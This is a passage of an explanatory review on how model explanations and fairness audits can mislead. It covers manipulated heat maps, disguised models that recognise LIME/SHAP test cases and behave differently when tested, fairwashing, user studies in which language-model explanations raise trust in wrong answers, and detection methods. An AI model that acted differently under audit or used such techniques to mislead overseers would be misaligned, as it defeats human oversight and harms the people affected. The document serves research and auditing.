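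Image networks contain a great many such switching points. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far a gradient-based map can change when someone alters the image and keeps the output constant:

change in the map ≤ greatest curvature × distance moved

Curvature measures how sharply the surface of equal output bends, and at a switching point the surface has a corner. Their remedy is to round off the corners in the copy of the network that produces the explanation, while the original still makes the decisions. This recovered the original heat maps. SmoothGrad, an existing technique, has a similar effect because it averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. In the lending example, averaging over applicants whose figures differ by a few units would give income and savings about half the weight each, both before and after the change. An attacker who knows about the smoothing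 can target the smoothed maps, but these were much harder to manipulate.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the model rather than the images. They trained three standard image networks a little further to produce both correct answers and misleading heat maps. Some of the altered networks produced maps that highlighted the edges of every picture, and others produced maps that avoided the pixels that had mattered most. Across 10,000 images, the manipulation succeeded more than half the time, by thresholds the researchers set themselves, in 17 of the 18 combinations of network, type of manipulation and explanation method. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

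Researchers also tried to swap two explanations, so that the map for "elephant" pointed to a fire engine in the same picture and the map for "fire engine" pointed to the elephant. The swap worked about 95% of the time on one network for one explanation method, and almost never on another network.

The new maps would be accurate if the extra training had changed what the networks relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this for one altered network by deleting pixels in order of importance. Deleting the pixels that the original map ranked highest damaged the altered network's predictions as much as it had damaged the original network's. Deleting the pixels that the new map ranked highest did less damage than deleting pixels at random. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the picture, and its new map was wrong.

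Heo and colleagues also applied the method to personal data, using a neural network that predicted income from the Adult Income dataset. According to the explanation, the network relied heavily on race and sex. After further training, its accuracy was essentially the same, but the explanation gave those two variables almost no weight. The researchers imagine a lazy developer who discovers a bias and finds it easier to hide the bias by retraining the model than to remove it.

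### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

Some heat maps mislead without any tampering. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing the network had learned remained. A map that explains the model should change a great deal as this happens. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely changed even when every weight was random.

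The second pair of methods gave results much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. Such maps can look convincing because they outline the object the viewer sees. With two further methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. However, the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map from a largely scrambled network for a real explanation.

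In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp's map for a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit as evidence.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images might explain part of this result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond to it, and a good method would then highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from one of two groups. Guided BackProp's map highlighted the espresso for the trained network and covered both photographs for a random one, so the method passed the test. They still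 accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but concluded that the test may be too weak to show which method is better.

Other researchers used the test to design or compare methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposed a correction that removed much of the leftover outline from the maps of randomised networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps responded to random weights for every method that, unlike Guided BackProp, leaves the network's gradients unmodified.

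The test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but a map that passes may still be wrong about which parts of the picture the model uses. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, and a year later Heo and colleagues manipulated its maps on between 67% and 99.9% of images, depending on the network and the method used.

### Test conditions and real use

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares Slack and colleagues' models to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In both cases, the engineers could mislead people without falsifying a reading, because the car or model behaved differently during the test than in use, and the people relying on the result saw only the test.

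Explanation tools can miss what a model does even when nobody intends it. A model learns from data about real people, so its training doesn't determine how it should treat a defendant with 2.3 earlier offences. LIME runs the model on artificial cases like this one, so it may describe the model's answers accurately but give the defendant little information about his own case. Partial dependence plots, which insurers use to show how a price varies with one input variable, are also made by running the model on artificial cases and can mislead in the same way.

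Heo and colleagues' networks also fit the condition, though less obviously because they contain no detector. Their heat maps depend on how the output would respond to slight changes in an image, and the extra training altered those responses while leaving nearly all the answers to real images unchanged. The altered dog photograph doesn't fit, because Dombrowski and colleagues left the model unchanged and exploited an unstable explanation method.

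One remedy is to make the explanation tool's test cases look like real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja did this with programs that learn the patterns in the training data and generate new cases from them. For example, if SHAP hides the price of a large house and fills in a typical price, it creates a large house with a price too low for its size, which a model can recognize as artificial. A generator that has learned that large houses cost more would fill in a higher price.

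In tests against disguised models that had data generators of the same kind, the best generators made LIME and SHAP much harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit. They helped LIME little on Communities and Crime, where many variables are shares of the population that have to add up to one. The generators probably missed such strict relationships, which a disguised model's detector can exploit. One of the three generators made LIME easier to deceive. IME, an older method that fills gaps with values from actual cases, was already fairly robust without any change.

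Using more realistic cases also has drawbacks. LIME's explanations of ordinary, undisguised models changed considerably once it used the generators, though SHAP's hardly changed. The generators also need training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to it.

Carmichael and Scheirer still used artificial cases, but compared the model's answers on them with its answers on the most similar real cases. If a model rates nearly all real defendants of a certain kind as high risk but an artificial defendant of that kind as low risk, the artificial case is suspect. Their program discards suspect cases and generates replacements before LIME or SHAP explains the decision. The corrected explanations closely matched those the tools gave without an attack.

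They also turned the comparison into a warning score for whole models. The score flagged every disguised model with no false alarms when the threshold was between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. With LIME, one undisguised model scored 0.11 and the lowest-scoring disguised model scored 0.12, so an inspector who didn't already know which models were disguised could easily have set the wrong threshold.

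A more recent proposal, *SHLIME* by Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), multiplies each variable's LIME score by its SHAP score to exploit a difference between the tools. LIME resists poor detectors but fails suddenly as detectors improve, while SHAP is affected earlier but fails gradually. Chauhan and colleagues first repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, with nearly identical results, and then tested the combination. By their measure, the combined explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and declined gradually after that. However, the detectors in this test were built for LIME or for SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one for the combination, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against a company that knew about it.

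The problem remains open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still lists both the altered images and the disguised models among known weaknesses. For the altered images, it recommends methods whose explanations can't change much when the input changes slightly. This stability would not expose a disguised model. On COMPAS, LIME named the same decoy as the main reason for every defendant in the test, so its explanations were already stable.

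## Do misleading explanations change what people believe?

An explanation that hides a model's bias does harm only if someone believes it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether people with legal training would believe such explanations. Their test case was bail, where an American judge decides whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail before trial.

### The bail experiment

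Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released between 1990 and 2009, with 37 input variables for each. They asked 47 law students, all of whom said they were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which variables a model should use and which it should leave out. The students clearly favored leaving out race and gender, and they most wanted a model to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

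The researchers then built a model that went against both preferences. It used race and gender, ignored the two variables the students wanted, and made correct predictions for 83% of the defendants held back for testing. Its if-then rules were readable, so the researchers could show it to some students directly and test whether people who understood it would accept it. The other students could not see the model, and each saw one of three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity.

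| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with both pairs of variables | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither pair | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the record | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each of 41 students saw one of the four explanations, chosen at random. They had no time limit and were warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They then answered yes or no to the question "Based on this explanation, would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and were asked for their reasons.

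Lakkaraju and Bastani's main result, that the misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, compares the last row with the first. Judging by the percentages, each group had about ten students, so 9.1% is probably one student in eleven. If one more student in that group had said yes, the ratio would have been about five. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but a difference between roughly one in eleven and eight in nine is very unlikely to be chance.

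Most of the effect came from leaving out race and gender. Adding the students' preferred variables had no effect when the rules still mentioned race, and the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people. The students' written reasons were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared. They treated a variable's absence from the explanation as evidence that the model ignored it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on what they could and could not conclude from four kinds of explanation, and reported that they also read too much into what an explanation left unspecified.

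The six remaining students could use an interactive tool to explore the model's behavior, for instance how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six students is a very small sample, and the remedy works only if the tool reports the model's behavior accurately.

The participants were students rather than judges, and their answers did not affect any real defendant. The study shows that a misleading explanation can persuade people who know the subject, but not how often this happens in court.

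### Perfect fidelity with the wrong reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can agree with a model in every case and still mislead. For example, a model might deny bail to all Black defendants in a town where everyone north of the river is Black and everyone south of it is white. The explanation "deny bail to anyone who lives north of the river" would match the model for every resident, so its fidelity would be 100%, yet it never mentions race. The two rules would differ only for Black defendants living in the south or white defendants living in the north, and no one in the town fits either description.

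Their proof has the same structure, with two variables that are always equal, one forbidden and one approved. The model's decisions depend on the forbidden variable, while the explanation uses the approved one.

Variables in real data rarely match so exactly, so a second theorem covers approximate cases. Call a model or explanation clean if it uses the approved variables and none of the forbidden ones. The theorem compares three kinds of disagreement, each measured as a share of cases:

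- a is how often the best readable explanation, free to use any variable, disagrees with the real model.
- r is how often the best clean model, however complicated, disagrees with the real model.
- c is the extra disagreement that results from explaining that clean model with clean rules instead of unrestricted ones.

Then a clean explanation exists for which

disagreement with the real model ≤ a + 2r + c

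The unrestricted explanation disagrees with the real model on a fraction a of cases. If the real and clean models disagree on a fraction r, the unrestricted explanation disagrees with the clean model on at most a + r, and the best explanation of the clean model does at least as well. Restricting that explanation to clean rules adds c to the bound, and comparing it with the real model adds another r, for a total of a + 2r + c. If a is 1%, r is 2% and c is 1%, some clean explanation has a fidelity of at least 94%. The fraction r is small when the permitted variables, such as a postcode, carry nearly the same information as race and gender.

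The theorem assumes that people trust any explanation that is clean and has high enough fidelity. The students required less, since 70% trusted the model based on rules that used neither pair of variables.

Unlike LaundryML, which changes some of the model's answers, this deception keeps nearly all of them and changes the reasons given. The rules that 88% of students accepted disagreed with the model on 1.8% of cases, so with two groups of equal size they could hide at most 3.6 percentage points of any gap between the groups. Running those rules on the defendants' records would reveal nearly all of the model's disparity, but the students only read the rules.

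### Explanations with nothing in them

The bail explanations contained a lot of accurate information, whereas Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, studied explanations that contained almost none. They took the idea from an older experiment in which people at a library copier were asked to let someone go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when given a real reason, and 93% agreed when told only "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first.

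Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who likes salad least of all foods. For lunch the app recommended a salad. Nobody chose it in the group that saw no explanations. Four out of ten chose it in the group that saw real explanations, as did four out of ten in the group that saw empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The two groups that saw explanations also gave similar ratings of trust.

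With ten people per group, a difference of four could be chance, and the researchers did not test their results statistically. The empty explanation also promised that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. All four people who followed the recommendation said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the empty reason did.

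Two other studies found the opposite. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-recognition experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

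One possible reason for the difference is that people can compare an explanation of a picture or a pop song with their own judgement, but few can check a calorie calculation. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) is consistent with this. Explanations from a symptom-checking app had little effect on trust when people already knew about the disease, but a larger effect when they didn't.

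### Data scientists misread the charts too

People with technical rather than legal training can also overlook problems in a model, even when they have tools meant to explain it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a version of the Adult Income data with several planted faults. In one, the researchers had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000. The participants explored a model trained on these data with either SHAP or a tool for models that are readable by design. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and commented: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

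In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the variables' names so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the people who saw the correct charts, but rated it just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of ratings were favourable. Everyone had a tutorial, but for each type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant.

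Some participants did use the tools as intended, asked what was happening at ages 37 and 38, and argued against using the model. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The survey did not include LIME, but *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested users of both tools. About three quarters of its 46 participants said the information was not enough to judge a new case.

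A later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), compared people who had such tools with people who didn't. It asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had static explanation charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The 2020 survey had no group without tools, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better without them. Interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, did not help.

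### Wrong answers from language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, and recent experiments have tested whether these arguments help people spot mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people with a high-school education a model's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right, and each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before it answers.

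| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support only part of this. Both raised acceptance of right answers by around 14 points. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small, and reasoning traces did not raise it at all. People shown a trace correctly judged whether an answer was right 60.4% of the time, the same as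 people shown arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for people shown only the answer.

The last column is more worrying. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the answer existed, yet people rated them the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, well ahead of the answering model's own working.

Other work found a clearer increase in misplaced reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including its wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or noticed contradictions within an explanation. Explanations can also make people overestimate how well they understand a model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions.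 Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The best contrary evidence comes from a study that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its prediction. They also agreed with more of its right answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5%. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check an argument line by line, which is much harder with a physics problem they couldn't solve themselves. That may explain why the benefit was so much larger than in Palod and colleagues' study. Seeing arguments for each possible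 answer may also help. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who saw them did better when the model's own guess was wrong.

Explanations sometimes make no measurable difference. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), ordinary counterfactual explanations had no significant effect on how much people relied on a model. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance, but not when key input variables were hidden. Kaur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which showing people a model's workings did not change their willingness to follow its predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a survey of such user studies found that their results on trust and performance were often inconsistent.

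### Findings about a model's internals

None of these experiments tested how lay readers or officials respond to a finding about a model's internals, such as a labelled feature or a proposed circuit. The closest is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), which tested general messages about language models rather than research findings. The messages affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models, but had mixed effects on how much people relied on the models' answers.

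The other studies support only limited conclusions about frontier developers. A law student who reads a list of bail rules can compare it with existing views about race and criminal records. Most people have no such views about a feature inside a neural network, which could make them more likely to believe a finding about it or lead them to ignore the finding. A regulator may have technical advisers, but the 2020 survey gives little reason to assume that advisers read unfamiliar charts correctly. A direct test would give officials the same report on a model with and without an interpretability finding, and ask whether they would allow the model's release.

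## Can an outside auditor detect a misleading explanation?

When Aïvodji and colleagues described fairwashing in 2019, they left detecting it to future work. An auditor has an advantage over the law students who read the bail rules, because she can test an explanation as well as read it. How much she learns depends on what the company lets her see and whether it can predict her test.

### Does the explanation still fit?

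An auditor can test an explanation on people it wasn't made for. If a company searches for fair-looking rules using one group of complainants, the rules may fit that group so closely that they fail on everyone else. The 2021 follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, ran this test on ten random splits of each dataset, setting aside 16.5% as complainants and another 16.5% as people the company had never seen. The fairwashed surrogates kept similar fidelity on the unseen people and looked about as fair. Fidelity dropped considerably in only a fraction of cases, so an auditor who relied on this test would miss most of the manipulated explanations.

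Building a fair-looking surrogate is the same task as training a fair model, with the black box's decisions in place of the true outcomes. Models trained to be fair on one group usually stay roughly as fair on similar people, so a surrogate should too. A company could shrink the remaining difference with existing techniques for keeping models fair on new data.

A misleading explanation may still match a model after the company updates it, so an update won't necessarily expose it to an auditor. The same researchers built a surrogate for one type of black box and compared it with three others. On Adult Income, a fairwashed surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to the other three. In some combinations, the surrogate did not transfer. The four black boxes learned the same task from the same data, so the experiment doesn't cover an update that changes a lender's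 policy.

The paper instead proposes that the auditor search, as described earlier, for the fairest and most unfair surrogates at a given fidelity. If even the fairest has a gap close to the black box's, nobody could have fairwashed the model at that fidelity with that kind of surrogate. If the range of gaps reaches zero, a surrogate with no gap is weak evidence that the model is fair. The search measures the risk of fairwashing, but it can't show that a particular company fairwashed its model.

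### Comparing mistakes between groups

The 2021 paper also suggested that fairwashed surrogates might have low fidelity for particular groups. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). Their auditor can't query the black box. She has the complainants' data, the decisions they received, and a surrogate from the company that she can run. For each group, she calculates how often the surrogate approves people the black box approved, and how often it approves people the black box refused.

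The lender's rules from earlier, which hide a gap of 0.20 at a fidelity of 0.90, do badly on this comparison:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the black box, and by the rules too | 250 of 300 (83%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Refused by the black box, but approved by the rules | 0 of 200 (0%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |

If the rules were only a simplification, their mistakes would probably affect men and women at similar rates. The detector measures the difference between the columns with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of rates are identical. It reports fairwashing when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

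The threshold can't be zero, because an honest surrogate also misreports the gap. Suppose that in both groups it approves a share T of the people the black box approved and a share F of those it refused. Then

surrogate's gap = black box's gap × (T − F)

With T at 0.95 and F at 0.05, a gap of 0.20 in the black box appears as 0.18 in the surrogate, even without manipulation. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore conclude that some fairwashing is unavoidable whenever the black box is unfair. The formula also limits how much a dishonest company can hide. A surrogate with equal rates in both groups can hide the gap completely only if T equals F, and then its answers are unrelated to the black box's.

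A company that knows the threshold can choose a surrogate that stays just below it. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated this on COMPAS with a black box whose gap was 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107. They regard this as evidence that the detector is robust, but the company could still halve the apparent gap, which is about what Aïvodji and colleagues required of their rule lists in 2019.

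A strict threshold may also flag companies that did little wrong. For the same type of black box on COMPAS, surrogates with slight fairwashing (5% on the researchers' scale) already had an average score of about 0.10. On the Portuguese bank data, the average was 0.033 for slight fairwashing and 0.036 for heavy fairwashing, so the score barely distinguished them. Shamsabadi and colleagues don't report how often a given threshold would flag an honest company.

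This auditor can use the decisions the complainants received to calculate the black box's gap, so she needs the detector only to find out whether the company rigged its explanation.

### One customer, one explanation

A customer who receives a single explanation can do little to check it. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that gives a misleading explanation to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their white shoes. The person turned away can confirm that she is wearing white shoes, but not that they were the reason.

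In the software version, the company makes its decision with a discriminatory model, builds a second model that ignores the sensitive variables and gives this person the same answer, and then explains the second model. Such a model is easy to find because, with two possible answers, half of all models that ignore the sensitive variables agree with any given decision. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that no single explanation from a remote service can rule out discrimination. They assumed that an explanation must give a sufficient reason for the decision, so vaguer explanations should be even easier to fake.

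An auditor can expose a misleading explanation by comparing several decisions. If a bouncer turns someone away for wearing white shoes but admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes weren't the reason. Similarly, an auditor can look for two applicants who are identical on every permitted variable but get different decisions from the model. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists whenever the model's decisions depend on a sensitive variable. Finding a pair proves the dependence, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

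To see how long the search might take, they trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and swapped sensitive details between real profiles. Swapping employment, sex and status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner together changed 4.25% of decisions. Swapping sex and status alone changed 0.27%. They calculate that a user would need to test 160 pairs when swapping all four details, and 2,555 when swapping only sex and status, to be 99% confident that no such pair exists. The standard formula gives lower numbers from the same percentages, about 106 and 1,700. Either way, most customers couldn't test that many pairs, but a regulator could unless the company limits the number of questions. Filling in random values exposed the model more often, in 8.09% of attempts, but a company might recognise such profiles as artificial.

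These networks relied little on the sensitive variables, which made the evidence rare. If swapping gender changed one decision in five, 21 pairs would be enough.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

So far, the auditor has had either real decisions or a model that answers her as it answers customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies a company that answers the auditor differently. Auditors usually have to announce an audit in advance, so a company could give fair answers during the audit and then return to its normal model. The paper mentions two cases involving Meta. Researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had given to scientists, and critics of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm pointed out that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Both discrepancies are documented, but neither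 shows that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

An earlier paper, *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), called an audit manipulation-proof if every model consistent with the answers has a gap within a small margin of the auditor's estimate. Such tricks would then be useless, because the company could switch to any of those models and the estimate would still be accurate within that margin. The guarantee assumes that the auditor knows what class of model the company uses. If the model is a simple weighted sum, its answers about some people restrict its possible answers about others, but a very flexible model is much less restricted.

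Any auditor who looks for manipulation needs some idea of which answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company also knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that are both plausible and fair. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor would know that the model was unfair before asking anything. This result applies to Shamsabadi and colleagues' detector, because the company knows its own past decisions and can calculate the detector's score in advance.

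The auditor therefore needs information that the company lacks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a private set of people whose correct outcomes she already knows. Suppose it contains 100 men, 60 of whom should be approved, and 100 women, 40 of whom should be, and that good models get 15% of such cases wrong. A company that wants to hide a gap of 0.20 between men's and women's approval rates has to change at least 20 of its 200 answers. Unless some of the changes correct mistakes, its error rate rises from 15% to 25%, and the auditor becomes suspicious.

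Their theorem gives the probability that she catches the company. It depends on the number of questions, the error rate she tolerates, and how far the correct outcomes in her data are from equal treatment of the two groups. If those outcomes show no gap, she has no chance of catching it, because fair answers can then also be accurate ones. If they are so unequal that fair answers only just stay within the tolerated error, she is certain to. The theorem assumes that:

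- the company's real model is within the tolerated error, so the test never accuses an honest company;
- the company changes as few answers as possible;
- all models within the tolerated error are equally likely.

The last assumption reflects the auditor's ignorance and is unlikely to be literally true.

In experiments on employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide fell to zero in the test of whether a celebrity was smiling, but not in the other three setups. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a tight limit. Employment is harder to predict, so a company can pass off altered answers as ordinary errors.

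A second record of the model's decisions would be better still. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that an auditor with answers from the unaltered model could detect inconsistencies directly, but usually can't get them, so they study how to use flawed sources instead. For a lender, the second record could be customers' decision letters. If the auditor enters a refused woman's details and the model approves her, either the company has updated the model since refusing her or it is answering the auditor differently from its customers.

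### Samples chosen by the company

Sometimes the company also supplies the test cases. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) describe an audit in which a company gives the auditor part of its data, and a supervisory authority with the right to see all of it can check whether that part is representative. The auditor divides the lower group approval rate by the higher one, and the result often has to be at least 0.8. Lafargue and colleagues work out mathematically how the company could build a sample that passes and otherwise resembles the full data as closely as possible.

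The authority can use four statistical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two distributions. The other three are based on the Wasserstein distance (how far the data must move to turn one distribution into the other), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many functions of the data. For these three, the authority draws many random samples from the full data and flags the company's sample if it is further from the full data than 95% of them.

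Lafargue and colleagues count a sample as caught if it fails any of the four tests. Using several tests makes sense because a company that knows which one to expect can build its sample to pass it. But each test wrongly flags 5% of honest samples, so together they could flag up to 20%.

Whether any of these tests works depends heavily on sample size. Suppose the lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.67. It passes with a sample in which it approved 55% of the men and 45% of the women. If the sample contains 100 people of each sex, approval rates in honest samples typically vary by about five points, so the manipulation looks like chance. With 2,000 of each, they vary by about one point, and the same shift is obvious. An authority with all the data can calculate the true ratio, so the tests would mainly help it show that the company cheated.

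### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also pass an honest audit and then replace its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, published in August, calculate how much unfairness it could add. An auditor checks the model's decisions on B people. Afterwards, the company may use any model that makes the same decisions about those B people. However well she chooses them, the company can increase the gap by at least

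(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, meaning those refused in the favoured group and those approved in the other. If B is larger than N, the bound is zero.

If 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women are approved, N is the 200 refused men plus the 200 approved women, or 400. If the auditor knows which people to check and checks 100 of those 400, the company can still raise the gap by 300/500, from 0.20 to 0.80. If she instead picks 100 at random from all 1,000, only about 40 of them will be among the 400, and the gap can reach about 0.92.

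An auditor usually also wants her sample to give a reasonable estimate of the gap, so she can't concentrate on the people whose results the company would most like to change. In the same example, if she must check equal numbers of men and women and estimate the gap to within 0.05, the increase she can't prevent rises from 0.60 to about 0.68.

The bound assumes a single audit and a company that can build any model it likes. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, which used logistic regressions and small neural networks, the company could add far less unfairness than the bound allows. On COMPAS with logistic regression, it could add little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of what a company could do with a simple model, and is more useful as a warning about very flexible ones.

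Later checks would limit the company further, and Verma and colleagues suggest studying repeated audits and monitoring after release. Cryptographic methods could also prove that the audited model is the one giving the answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that these methods need the company's cooperation and had not yet been adopted in 2025.

### What each level of access supports

| What the auditor has | What she can conclude | What she has to assume |
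|---|---|---|
| The explanation only | What the company claims, and whether the claim contradicts itself | Everything about how the model really behaves |
| Questions to the model | Whether an explanation fits the decisions she tests, and, from one matching pair with different decisions, that a sensitive variable matters | The model answers her as it answers customers |
| Data she chose and kept private | The gap among those people, and sometimes that the company altered its answers | Her data are representative, their outcomes are correct, and honest models are accurate enough |
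| The model's weights | The gap on any cases she has, with no limit on questions | The company uses the same weights for its customers |

The studies in this section mostly consider auditors who don't have the weights, so the last row is an inference. An auditor with her own copy of the model could query it without revealing her questions to the company, which then couldn't adjust the answers one by one. She would still need realistic data, in case the company had disguised the model the way Slack and colleagues did. The weights also wouldn't show whether the company uses that model for its everyday decisions. To check, she could run customers' applications through her copy and compare the results with the decisions the customers received.

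## What happened when regulated industries had to explain their models?

Lenders, insurers and hospitals use models on people who can often ask for reasons, so these industries also use the explanation methods that researchers attacked in experiments. Critics usually complain that companies' explanations satisfy a requirement without telling people what they need to know, which is a milder charge than forgery.

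### "Explainability theater" and its relatives

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy" in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), an article on European data protection law, in which a right to an explanation gives people only the illusion of a remedy. Most people who are refused a loan lack the time, money and expertise to act on an explanation. Consent has the same weakness in privacy law, where people routinely agree to terms they haven't read. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on companies, such as assessing a system's risks before using it, and in outside certification.

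The phrase "explainability theater" is harder to attribute. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, a 2025 article written with the consulting firm BCG and republished in full by Data Privacy Brasil, asks organisations how they can avoid it. The article uses the phrase once, in quotation marks, without defining it or claiming to have coined it. The phrase resembles "security theater", security expert Bruce Schneier's name for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

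The article reports that 77% of a panel of 30 experts rejected the idea that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Several feared that people who can't see why a system reached its answer will rubber-stamp it. One panellist, Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, thought modern systems had become so complex that explainability was a fallacy.

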